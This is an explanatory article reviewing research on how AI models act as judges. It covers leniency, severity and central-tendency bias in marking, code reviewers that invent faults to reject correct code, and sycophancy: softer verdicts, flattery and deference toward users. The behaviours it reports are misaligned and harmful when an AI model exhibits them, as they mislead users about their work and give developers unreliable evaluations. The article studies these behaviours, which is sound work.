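Here g is the share of the producer's work that is right, a is the share the judge calls right, and TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. With a TPR of 96 percent and a TNR of 25 percent, a = 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g) = 0.75 + 0.21g. If a producer is right half the time, the judge therefore calls 85.5 percent of its work right. For producers that are right 30 and 70 percent of the time, the judge's figures are 81.3 and 89.7 percent, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to about 8.

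If a developer tests 100 outputs from each of these two producers, the 95 percent interval for the apparent difference runs from about −1 to 18 points. She can't be sure there is any difference, even though one producer is right more than twice as often as the other. But the formula assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every producer. If weak producers make cruder mistakes that are easier to catch, the apparent gap will be wider.

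The inflation also depends on how much of the work is bad. In the Singapore data, only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. A judge that correctly identified 96 percent of valid feedback and 25 percent of invalid feedback would call 94.4 percent of it all valid, which is less than 2 points too high. Its verdicts would be correct about 91 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for a judge that accepted everything without reading it.

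Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least lenient of the fourteen judges. It rejected 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback, the highest share, but accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback, the lowest share. The largest error any judge made about a producer was an underestimate. One judge rated 75.2 percent of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback as valid, while the human experts rated 92.8 percent as valid. A majority vote of all fourteen judges was still lenient, rejecting only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised that to 30.9 percent.

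### Half a point more than the experts

Leniency distorted comparisons much less in a study of merchant risk. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Visa, asked five models to explain what makes some kinds of merchant riskier than others, from grocery stores to telemarketers. The same five models and 26 payments industry experts then scored all the explanations out of ten. The experts didn't know which model had written each one.

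The five AI judges and five targets made 25 pairs, and in 23 of them the judge's mark was higher than the experts' average. The mean difference was 0.46 points when the judges could see which model had written each explanation and 0.43 when they couldn't, so showing the names hardly changed the mean difference.

Five of the 25 marks were ones that models gave themselves, and two of those were more than a point above the experts'. Wang and colleagues' figures make it possible to leave the self-marks out:

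| Explanations by | 26 experts | The other four models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.88 | 9.39 | +0.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 9.13 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 8.57 | +0.37 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 8.37 | +0.32 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.31 | +0.58 |

The average difference only falls to 0.42, so most of the inflation is leniency towards all work. This leniency is also close to the constant bonus that the score equation assumes. The models ranked the five sets of explanations in the same order as the experts did, and the gap between best and worst was almost the same (1.08 points against 1.15). The leniency therefore wouldn't matter to someone who used these judges only to pick the best set.

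However, the experts gave even the weakest set 7.7 out of ten, so the study can't show whether these models would also have been generous to a poor explanation, or more so. Half a point is also modest compared with the disagreement among the experts, whose marks for a single set had standard deviations of 0.67 to 0.88, so many individual experts must have been as generous as the average model.

### Student essays and the pull of the middle

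Times Higher Education covered *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) under the headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). The paper's average results support the headline, but its results for individual students were quite different.

Kay and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university out of 100. Each version marked the essays under four conditions. In two it had only the marking rubric, and in the other two it also saw human marks, in one case with the human markers' feedback. The original marks averaged 66.1. Of the eight sets of AI marks, seven had a higher average, by up to 7.3 points, although one of those seven differences was too small to be conclusive. The eighth set averaged 3.6 points lower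 than the original marks.

The averages conceal that the AI tended to give weak essays higher marks than the human marker did, and excellent essays lower ones. Kay and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the AI mark from the human one. It predicts an AI mark of about 66 for an essay that the human marker gave 50, and about 67 for one that the human marker gave 80. Random variation doesn't account for this, because when the same AI model marked the same essay five times, its overall marks typically had a standard deviation of only 1.5 to 2 points.

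A marker that crowds scores towards the middle of the scale has a central tendency bias. This is different from leniency, but it looks like leniency to anyone who sees only weak work. Suppose a marker moves every score halfway towards 65, so that an essay worth 50 gets 57.5 and one worth 80 gets 72.5. In a class whose essays deserve an average of 55, the marker raises the average by 5 points and seems lenient, but in a class that deserves 75, it lowers the average by 5 points. A struggling student who uses it to check a draft will be reassured by an inflated mark, while the best student in the year will get a mark that is too low.

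Part of the 16 points may come from the human marks, though. Only one person marked each essay, and a single marker's very low mark is more likely than usual to be too low. If two human markers' scores correlate at, say, 0.6 and average 66.1, then an essay that one of them gives 50 will get about 66.1 − 0.6 × 16.1 = 56.4 from the other. So even a second human would appear to add about 6 points to the weak essays and take a similar amount off the strong ones. Kay and colleagues suggest comparing AI marks with a consensus of several human markers, which would remove much of this effect.

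In a larger study with better human marks, AI models still marked towards the middle of the range. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three universities. The human marks were official and had been through each university's moderation process. All three models marked several points lower than the humans when the human mark was 75, and several points higher when it was 50. The researchers had chosen the best prompt for each model from a range that included some with information about the expected spread of marks. These differences are much smaller than Kay and colleagues' 13 to 16 points, possibly because of the better human marks, newer models or more careful prompts.

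Researchers don't know why the models do this. Kay and colleagues suspect that one cause is that rubrics often separate the top grades by a single adjective, such as "excellent" or "outstanding". An experienced marker has learned from other essays what those words mean in practice, but a model that has only the rubric has little reason to prefer one to the other. Showing the models human marks helped only a little.

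### A judge with almost no average error

AI judges aren't always off the mark on average. In *PsychAgent*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three AI counselling systems, one of them their own. Two human raters and Google's Gemini 3 scored 522 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception. The average scores were:

| Counselling system | Human A | Human B | Gemini 3 |
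|---|---|---|---|
| PsychAgent | 4.295 | 4.370 | 4.303 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.943 | 4.024 | 4.039 |
| TheraMind | 3.743 | 3.649 | 3.573 |

Gemini 3's scores were within about 0.12 points of the human average for every system, and slightly below it overall. Its scores for the best and worst systems were 0.73 points apart, compared with 0.55 for one human and 0.72 for the other, so they weren't bunched more tightly than the humans' scores.

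Even with matching averages, the model's scores could be far off on individual dialogues, so Yang and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.675 between the two humans, and 0.770 and 0.877 between Gemini 3 and each of them, which can happen if the model's scores tend to fall between theirs. This is good evidence that an AI judge can score a subjective task without being lenient or severe. But the averages are all between 3.5 and 4.4, so, as with the merchant explanations, the comparison covers mostly competent work.

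### Reviewers that reject correct code

The most striking results on severity come from code review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct solution and one containing a bug. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether it met the written requirement. The simplest of three prompts asked for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked the model to explain the fault and fix the code if its answer was no.

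When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2 percent of the correct solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems. With the fullest prompt, it rejected 73.2 percent. In MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the figure rose from 35.9 to 87.9 percent. On HumanEval, the fullest prompt reduced the number of buggy solutions that GPT-4o accepted from 4 to 0, but increased the number of correct solutions that it rejected from 43 to 120.

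The other models were mostly severe too, though the prompt affected few of them as strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections on HumanEval rose from 26.2 to 36.0 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 25.6 to 34.1. Llama 3.1 8B rejected more than half of the correct code under every prompt. Mistral Small 3.1, by contrast, became slightly more lenient on HumanEval when asked for an explanation. On QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known bugs, it accepted 40 percent of the faulty programs when asked for only a verdict.

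Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 mistaken rejections. In 48.2 percent of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1 percent, it faulted the code for breaking a requirement the task never stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models were inventing faults rather than holding code to a high standard.

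Asking for reasons doesn't always make a judge strict. The Singapore judges had to write an analysis of each item before their verdict, and they still approved nearly all of them. The prompts may have steered the judges towards different answers. In the Singapore study, the worked example opened with a piece of feedback that the model judge approved. In Jin and Chen's fullest prompt, two of the three steps applied only if the code had failed. That prompt required the verdict in the first step, before any explanation, so the extra rejections can't have come from problems the model found while explaining itself.

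### Do stronger models mark more severely?

Differences in ability may explain some of the variation between judges. In the study by Margalit and colleagues, twelve models marked one another's answers, and those that ranked higher gave lower scores (a correlation of −0.685). If better models are harsher because they notice more mistakes, their lower scores are more accurate, and a generous score from a weak model should count for less.

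Margalit and colleagues are rightly cautious about what the correlation shows. With only twelve models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.18 to −0.90, so the relationship could be anything from faint to very strong. Ranking models by peer marks would also produce some of the correlation automatically. Suppose one model marks everybody a point too low. Each rival's average comes from eleven peers, so it drops by about 0.09 points. The severe model's own average stays the same because its marks don't count towards it, so it gains on its rivals without doing better work. The effect is small, but it could matter when several models have similar averages.

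The merchant-risk study also suggests that more capable models are stricter judges, though it too had very few judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose explanations the experts liked best, scored GPT-5.1's explanations 0.33 points lower than the other judges did on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which the experts ranked lower, scored several of the models more generously. A convincing test would measure each judge's ability on problems with known answers and its severity on a fixed set of work by outsiders.

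### What decides the direction

Many of these results fit Spiliopoulou and colleagues' equation without its term for self-preference:

$$s = c + b\,q$$

Here q is the real quality of the work, s the judge's score, c a constant and b the amount by which the score rises for each extra point of quality. When b is less than 1, the judge overrates everything below a certain quality and underrates everything above it. The crossing point is c/(1 − b). For the typical Singapore judge, with c = 0.75 and b = 0.21, it is 0.75/0.79, or about 95 percent. The same calculation works for any judge that gives a pass or fail verdict:

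| Judge | Score for a producer that is right 30% of the time | 70% | 95% | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of programming feedback | 81% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same feedback | 58% | 73% | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, verdict only | 24% | 52% | 70% | 9% |
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, with explanation and fix | 8% | 19% | 25% | 0% |

Whether a judge looks lenient therefore depends on the work it receives. Gemini 2.5 Pro would overrate a producer that is right half the time by 15 points and underrate one that is right 95 percent of the time by 13. The essay markers switched from overrating to underrating at a mark of about 66 in Kay and colleagues' study and between the upper 50s and the low 60s in the Cambridge study. The mix of work also affects how accurate a judge seems. The Cambridge researchers' models put essays in the right degree class 63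 percent of the time at Cambridge, 53 percent at Nottingham and 35 percent at Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect this is because marks varied least at Cambridge and most at Manchester Metropolitan. A marker that gives nearly every essay a middling grade will be right more often when most essays deserve one.

The task can move the crossing point from one end of the scale to the other. GPT-4o was among the fourteen models in the Singapore study, where most judges accepted bad feedback, but it also rejected most of the correct code in Jin and Chen's fullest test. The choice of model matters too. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of computer science marks, Qwen marked leniently and DeepSeek marked the same answers strictly.

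The scale itself probably affects scores. On the British essay scale, students in Kay and colleagues' course typically got between 52 and 75, so a mark in the 60s is an obvious safe choice when the right mark is unclear. In the merchant-risk study, the rubric reserved 9 and 10 for the best work, but the experts' averages were already between 7.7 and 8.9. A safe score there would be near the top, so a cautious judge would look generous. A pass or fail verdict has no middle option, so the judge has to choose one or the other even when the right verdict is unclear.

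An AI judge can switch from marking below humans to marking above them even when the task, scale, model and essays stay the same. When GPT-5.1 Instant marked Kay and colleagues' essays using only the rubric, with a new chat for each essay, its average was 3.6 points below the human one. When it marked them one after another in a single chat, its average was 7.3 points above. Kay and colleagues don't know why, and because the essays always came in the same order, they can't yet tell whether the marks drifted upwards as the chat went on. Subtracting 7.3 points from every mark would correct the average in the single chat, but would leave marks from separate chats almost 11 points too low on average.

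## Softer verdicts when the author is the user

The suspicion that AI judges go easy on their users dates from a 2023 experiment. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on solutions to mathematics problems, 300 short arguments and 400 poems. Language models had written the arguments and poems. The researchers first asked about each text without indicating what the user thought, then repeated the request with added remarks such as "I wrote the poem", "I did not write the poem", "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem".

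GPT-4 then read two comments on the same text, one written with the remark and one without, and chose the more positive. Feedback positivity is the share of texts for which the comment written with the remark won:

$$\text{feedback positivity} = \frac{\text{texts with a more positive comment after the remark}}{\text{all texts}}$$

A remark that makes no difference gives a positivity of about 50 percent. The assistants' comments tended to become more positive when the user said she had written or liked the text, and more negative when she said she disliked it. Sharma and colleagues measure the overall bias as the positivity after a favourable remark minus the positivity after an unfavourable one. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) applied this method to Starling-LM, a small open model, on 200 poems. Its positivity was 70 percent when the user liked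 the poem and 7 percent when she disliked it, a gap of 63 points.

The user's remarks could change the substance of a comment as well as its tone. One argument correctly explained why the sun looks white from space. Claude 2 called it "a strong scientific argument" when the user said she liked it, but when she said she disliked it, Claude 2 replied that it "rests on a flawed premise" and denied that sunlight is a true mix of all visible colours.

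Of the two favourable remarks, "I wrote the poem" states who the author is, so a warmer comment points to a relationship effect. The other, "I really like the poem", gives an opinion about its quality, and a model that follows it is showing scoring deference. Starling-LM's 63 points come entirely from remarks that give an opinion.

Feedback positivity also measures only how often a comment became warmer, not by how much. If every comment gained one kind adjective, the score could be 100 percent. The comparisons are noisy too. Papadatos and Freedman found that GPT-4 changed its choice in 17.5 percent of cases when they swapped the order of the two comments, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Random errors of this kind pull the measure towards 50 percent and make a real bias look smaller.

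*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) repeats the feedback test on assistants with different personas, some designed to be sycophantic. The most sycophantic persona was the quickest to abandon correct answers under pressure. But the ordinary assistant was about as likely as a sycophantic one to give warmer feedback when the user said she liked the work. So a developer who tests only whether a model sticks to its answers learns little about how it will judge a user's essay.

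### What a stated author does to a number

Experiments that change only the stated author and record a numeric score have mostly found small shifts. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models scored their agreement with the same statements with no source named, and with a person or a language model named as the source. The label "LLM" lowered the average score by 0.85 percent for Mistral, 0.53 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 percent for Grok 2. The label "a person" also lowered these models' scores slightly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that when the stated author of insecure code patches changed, a model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

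In these experiments, however, the stated author was a stranger, another model or the judge itself. Those labels shifted scores only slightly, but "the user wrote this" could still have a larger effect, because a judge may inflate a score that the user will read.

### The same conduct, as a stranger's and as the user's

The best evidence on users concerns verdicts on their behaviour. Li and colleagues had their seven models judge 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, both as a third party's account and as the user's own message. For three of the models, the shares of critical verdicts withheld from users correspond to these numbers of posts:

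| Model | Narrators at fault, as third parties | Verdicts withheld from the user | Narrators at fault, as users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 of 200 | 52 (27.7%) | 136 |
| GPT-5 | 143 of 200 | 58 (40.6%) | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 | 175 of 200 | 81 (46.3%) | 95 |

The last column includes the few narrators whom a model cleared as third parties but faulted as users: two for GPT-5, one for Llama and none for Claude. Claude withheld the smallest share of its critical verdicts, but it had more of them than the other models, so it softened its verdict on almost as many posts as GPT-5 did.

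"Withheld" covers replies that defended the user and replies that offered sympathy without judging her, since both counted as finding no fault. GPT-4.1 labelled the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators.

Li and colleagues also tested the models on a second set of 400 posts, from a forum for unpopular opinions, using the labels agreement, partial agreement, disagreement and no stance. The models almost never went from disagreeing with a stranger's opinion to fully agreeing with the same opinion from a user. Instead, Llama softened 46.8 percent of its disagreements to partial agreement, and GPT-4o softened 13.2 percent. GPT-5 often switched to taking no stance, doing so on 17.6 percent of the opinions it had disagreed with and 23.5 percent of those it had partly agreed with. In one typical evasion, a user complained of hypocrisy between political groups,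 and the models replied that online discussions can become heated.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of telling a model the user's mood. They added a line to the system prompt (the background instructions a developer gives a model) saying that the user had recently been feeling lonely, distressed, sad, angry, happy, content or optimistic. Averaged over the seven models, loneliness raised the share of critical verdicts that they withheld by 12.9 percentage points, and distress raised it by 10.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by between 17.1 and 25.0 points depending on the mood. Claude and Llama changed least, although Claude's share rose by 16.0 points when the user herself mentioned her distress earlier in the conversation.

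Li and colleagues conclude that a low mood signals vulnerability, which suppresses criticism when the user may need it most. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because even joy, which had the weakest effect, raised the share by 7.8 points, well over half the increase for loneliness. Any personal remark might raise it. The study could have tested this with a neutral remark, such as the user saying they had just moved house.

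For opinions, users' negative moods mostly led to evasion. When GPT-4o knew that the user was angry, the share of its disagreements that turned into replies with no stance rose by 63.2 percentage points. GPT-4o had originally disagreed with only about 38 opinions, so the rise amounts to about 24 replies.

### Asking the same question both times

Part of the gap between strangers and users could come from the request for comment, which only the third-party prompt contained. This is somewhat less likely because people post on the forum to find out whether they were wrong. The problem doesn't affect the extra effect of mood, because neither of the versions compared included a request.

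Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, kept the question the same. They used discussions between Wikipedia editors that end in a personal attack, and asked four models whose behaviour had been more problematic. In one version, every speaker had a username. In another, the word "Me" replaced the attacker's username, both beside his messages and in the list of possible answers. Nothing else changed. The models blamed the attacker this often:

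| Model | Attacker has a username | Attacker is "Me" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 42.8% | −19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 45.2% | −18.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9% | 56.8% | −3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.9% | 75.8% | −2.1 |

The new name barely changed how often the models said the conversation ended in an attack (75.8 percent against 75.0), but it did lower the blame they assigned. The average drop in blame grew from 8.2 points to 9.9 when the researchers removed the attack from the transcript, leaving the models to judge from the earlier messages.

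These drops may overstate the favour, because some models may avoid the answer "Me", which could refer to the model itself. Farzi and colleagues found signs of avoidance when they gave the name "Me" to an innocent speaker and asked who had made the attack. With two speakers, accuracy rose by 13.1 points, since ruling out "Me" leaves only the right answer. The gain disappeared with six speakers. Replacing the username with another odd label would separate favour towards the narrator from reluctance to choose a strange answer.

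The strongest of the four models barely responded to the change, which suggests that a capable model shows the user little favour when asked a direct question with fixed answers. Li and colleagues' models were mostly larger and wrote free-form replies, so both results can be right. A user who asks "Was I wrong, yes or no?" may well get a harsher verdict than one who only tells her story.

### When favouring the user costs someone else

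In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) had models settle a bet between the user and a friend, so that favouring the user would harm someone else, unlike praising the user's essay. They took 100 factual questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The user had given the right answer in half of the prompts, and the friend in the other half. Each was also named first half the time. An unbiased judge would declare the user the winner in 50 percent of cases, even if it got some facts wrong.

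| Model | User wins when right | User wins when wrong | User wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 18.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82.8% | 3.4% | 43.1% |

Gemini and GPT-4o tended to favour the user, while Mistral and Claude tended to favour the friend. Claude sided with the user in 82.8 percent of the cases where she was right, and with the friend in 96.6 percent of the cases where he was right.

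The order of the answers also affected the verdicts, for Gemini almost as much as who gave them. Gemini declared the user the winner about 12 points more often than the friend overall, and about 11 points more often when the prompt named her last than when it named her first. If the prompts had always named the user last, the effect of order would have looked like sycophancy. The evidence for the smaller leans is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Ben Natan and Tsur sent each prompt 50 times at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and counted all 20,000 answers per model as independent, even though they came from only 100 questions.

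Two further experiments had no bet. The user either gave an answer and asked "Am I right?" or quoted her friend's answer and asked "Is my friend right?" The bias against the user disappeared, and all four models said yes more often to the user than about the friend, although for one of them the difference was within the margin of error. Ben Natan and Tsur call the contrast "moral remorse", meaning that Claude and Mistral overcorrect when pleasing the user would harm a third party. A simpler explanation is possible, because the bet shows the model two rival answers, while "Am I right?" shows it only one. Seeing the second answer may remove the favour towards the user, whether or not anybody loses money. An experiment with two answers and no stakes would distinguish between the two explanations.

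### Praise beyond what the work warrants

A judge can overrate a user's work without changing its verdict, by praising the work too highly. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this called SyPr. It takes the user's expected level of ability, her contribution and the model's reply, and compares the praise in the reply with the praise the contribution deserves.

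A language model first goes through the reply sentence by sentence. It labels each piece of praise by its target, which can be the person ("you're brilliant"), the process ("you thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("that's a strong argument"), and gives it an intensity m between 0 and 1. Observed praise for target t is the sum of these intensities:

$$P_t = \sum_{i:\,t_i=t} m_i$$

Warranted praise depends on the quality of the contribution, V, and the expected ability of the user, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

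$$W_t = \alpha_t\,\sigma\big(\beta_{t0} + \beta_{t\Delta}(V-E)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Users who do better than expected deserve more praise, up to a limit of α. The excess is whatever praise remains after subtracting the warranted amount, and never less than zero. SyPr adds up the excess for the three targets, with a weight λ for each:

$$X_t = \max(0,\;P_t - W_t), \qquad \text{SyPr} = \sum_t \lambda_t X_t$$

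Suppose an essay has a quality of 0.6, and the reply contains two pieces of outcome praise with intensities of 0.5 and 0.3, so P = 0.8. Let α = 2, β₀ = −1, β_Δ = 5 and λ = 1. If the author is a ten-year-old with an expected ability of 0.3, then V − E = 0.3 and the warranted praise is 2 × σ(0.5) ≈ 1.24. The reply contains less praise than that, so the excess is 0 and the praise is fair encouragement. If the author is a professor with an expected ability of 0.9, then V − E = −0.3 and the warranted praise is 2 × σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.15. The same reply then has an excess of about 0.65, which makes it flattery.

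Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the real parameters from replies that two of them had labelled by hand as warranted or excessive, and then tested four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 12.0 percent of replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.1 percent, Qwen3 30B in 29.0 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3 percent. The rate varied more by subject than by model. In moral reasoning it was 41.9 percent for Claude, 53.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 percent for DeepSeek, while in chemistry Claude's rate was only 0.3 percent. A shallow moral argument can pass for a thoughtful one, which is harder in chemistry, where an answer is right or wrong. The models most often overpraised when they called a contribution insightful or nuanced.

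SyPr agrees with human judgement fairly well. It scores a reply that the researchers labelled excessive above one that they didn't 91.9 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent when GPT-5.4 judges the replies directly. SyPr's figure was 84.3 percent when the labels came from two experienced schoolteachers who had seen only a definition of praise. It is less reliable for measuring how often praise is excessive. In the sample that the researchers labelled by hand, Claude praised excessively in 29.6 percent of moral reasoning replies and 5.7 percent of chemistry replies, a real difference but a smaller one than SyPr shows.

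The models also adjusted their praise very little to what was warranted. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted conversations into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, the warranted amount rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but the observed amount rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Taken literally, these figures mean that GPT-5.4 overpraised the weakest contributions and underpraised the best, much as the essay markers pulled their marks towards the middle. The 8.12 is somewhat doubtful, though. Excess praise counts as zero whenever warranted praise exceeds observed praise, by however much, so the hand labels do little to fix the upper end of the scale.

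SyPr measures inflation against human norms for praise and doesn't compare users with strangers. Some of the excess is probably general leniency, since the models in Zhao and colleagues' study often praised very weak answers by students who weren't their users.

One of the experiments is relevant to the missing request in Li and colleagues' design. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1 to 15.2 percent, Qwen's from 20.4 to 37.7, DeepSeek's from 29.1 to 35.6 and Claude's from 10.0 to 13.9. So an open request for an opinion doesn't stop models from flattering. It may also draw out more criticism, which SyPr doesn't measure, so the gap Li and colleagues found could shrink even as praise increased.

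### Training on approval

The leading explanation is that developers train assistants on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its replies higher. If people like to hear that their work is good, an assistant trained this way will learn to praise it.

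Sharma and colleagues looked for this incentive in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or well written they were, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would prefer a reply. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also raised the chance. No single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points.

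The reward model for Claude 2 had learned some of the same preference. When Sharma and colleagues gave it replies to users who held a common misconception, it preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred the correction when that came with an explanation, although for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable reply 45 percent of the time. Claude 2's feedback on users' texts also became more biased during reinforcement learning, but it was already biased at the start, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

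Not every reward model pushes in this direction. Papadatos and Freedman had a language model write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the gap between comments on liked and disliked poems widened with a reward model called UltraRM but narrowed with another, Starling-RM. They suggest two reasons. Starling-RM learned only from AI-generated preferences, so it was not directly exposed to people's fondness for agreement, although the AI that supplied those preferences was itself somewhat sycophantic. Starling-RM is also the smaller of the two and may not have been capable enough to learn the pattern. However, a model that its developers had trained on Starling-RM by reinforcement learning was slightly more sycophantic than the model they started from. Training on approval can make a model favour the user, but how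 much depends on whose approval it is and on the training method.

Training text may also contribute. Farzi and colleagues point out that in collections of posts about personal conflicts, readers blame the narrator less often than the other people involved. A model could learn from this that whoever says "I" is usually in the right, even without a tendency to seek approval. That would fit the drop in blame for "Me", but it wouldn't explain why a user's mood matters.

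The bets don't fit either explanation well. A model that had learned only to please its user, or to trust whoever says "I", should favour the user in a bet too, but Claude and Mistral did the opposite. Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that human raters also rewarded fairness towards other people, but they haven't tested this.

### Encouragement and accuracy

A teacher might say that some of this generosity helps, because beginners who hear only about their faults give up. Research on praise partly supports this. In the studies that Vennemeyer and colleagues review, praise can increase motivation and persistence, especially when it is for how someone worked. Praise for being clever is riskier because it can tie a person's self-worth to success and leave them less resilient after failure. Praise also seems to help only when the person believes they have earned it.

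None of these benefits requires a softer verdict. The teacher can tell a student that her second draft is much better organised than her first and still give it a 5. AI judges can do something similar. Li and colleagues found that replies which disagreed with a user's opinion often contained a good deal of emotional support, though the most supportive replies took no stance. The researchers propose training models to treat an empathetic tone and the verdict separately.

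People can partly tell enthusiasm from flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 participants rate chatbots in written conversations. The ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Participants thought better of chatbots that seemed excited and worse of obsequious ones, so a judge could be enthusiastic without flattering anyone. But they also found the more sycophantic chatbots more empathetic, and the researchers worry that the warmth people want may be what makes a chatbot sycophantic. Their studies can't settle this, because the later ones used one set of chatbots instructed to be agreeable and flattering and another instructed to challenge the user. Neither set was instructed to be warm while challenging the user, as a good teacher tries to be.

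A lenient verdict in a neutral tone is harder for a user to notice. According to Stanford University (2026), sycophantic replies in a study of personal advice rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. Participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as objective equally often. A student who distrusts gushing comments may therefore still accept an inflated judgement if it is written in neutral language.

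A separate mark on a fixed scale would give her a firmer verdict. Praise can properly depend on who she is, as it does in SyPr, where the child deserves more praise than the professor for the same essay, but the mark should not, so both should get a 6.

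## Scores that follow claims, challenges and labels of status

A student who gets a 6 may reply that her essay is worth a 9, and the judge may defer to her. An earlier score left in the prompt, the answers of other AI agents or a label such as "expert" can have a similar effect, even on a judge that could have reached a verdict alone.

### When a claim is evidence

Judges should sometimes change their marks. If the student points to a source that the judge overlooked, a higher mark is a correction. Even a bare opinion can carry information, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

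$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{good work})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{poor work})}$$

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an essay deserves a pass, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A second marker, who passes 80 percent of good essays and 40 percent of poor ones, says it should pass. A good essay is twice as likely as a poor one to get that verdict, so the odds double to 3 to 1 and the probability rises to 75 percent. If the essay's author would say it deserves a pass whether it was good or poor, her claim should leave the judge at 60 percent.

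To separate the two kinds of movement, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral or that a culture would accept it. The prompt contained no opinion, an unnamed third party's opinion or the same opinion from the user. If a model answered 60, 66 and 75 percent, the first 6 points would be the weight it gives to anybody's opinion, and the other 9 would depend on the opinion being the user's. Atwell and colleagues found robust evidence of this extra shift. Some of it could be reasonable if users know more than strangers do. The method could also underestimate the shift, because a user who mentions a stranger's opinion may be hinting at her own.

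They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked each model how likely a claim was before and after some evidence, and how likely the evidence was if the claim was true or false. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the later probability should have been. This method doesn't require an answer key, so it works for moral questions. Deference to the user generally increased the error in models that already changed their estimates too much in response to evidence. In a model that changes its estimates too little, deference can accidentally bring the answer closer to the calculated one.

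### The same argument as a follow-up and side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether an argument persuades a model more when it comes as a user's reply. They gave eight models 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic knowledge. For each model, they picked questions on which another model had reasoned to a different answer. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

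The first model then saw the rival's full reasoning, either as a follow-up in the same conversation or in a new prompt that showed both answers and asked which was more accurate. On average, models adopted the rival answer 56.1 percent of the time in the follow-up and 43.6 percent of the time side by side. The table covers only the cases in which the model had been right and the rival's reasoning was wrong:

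| Model | Gave up a right answer after a follow-up | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
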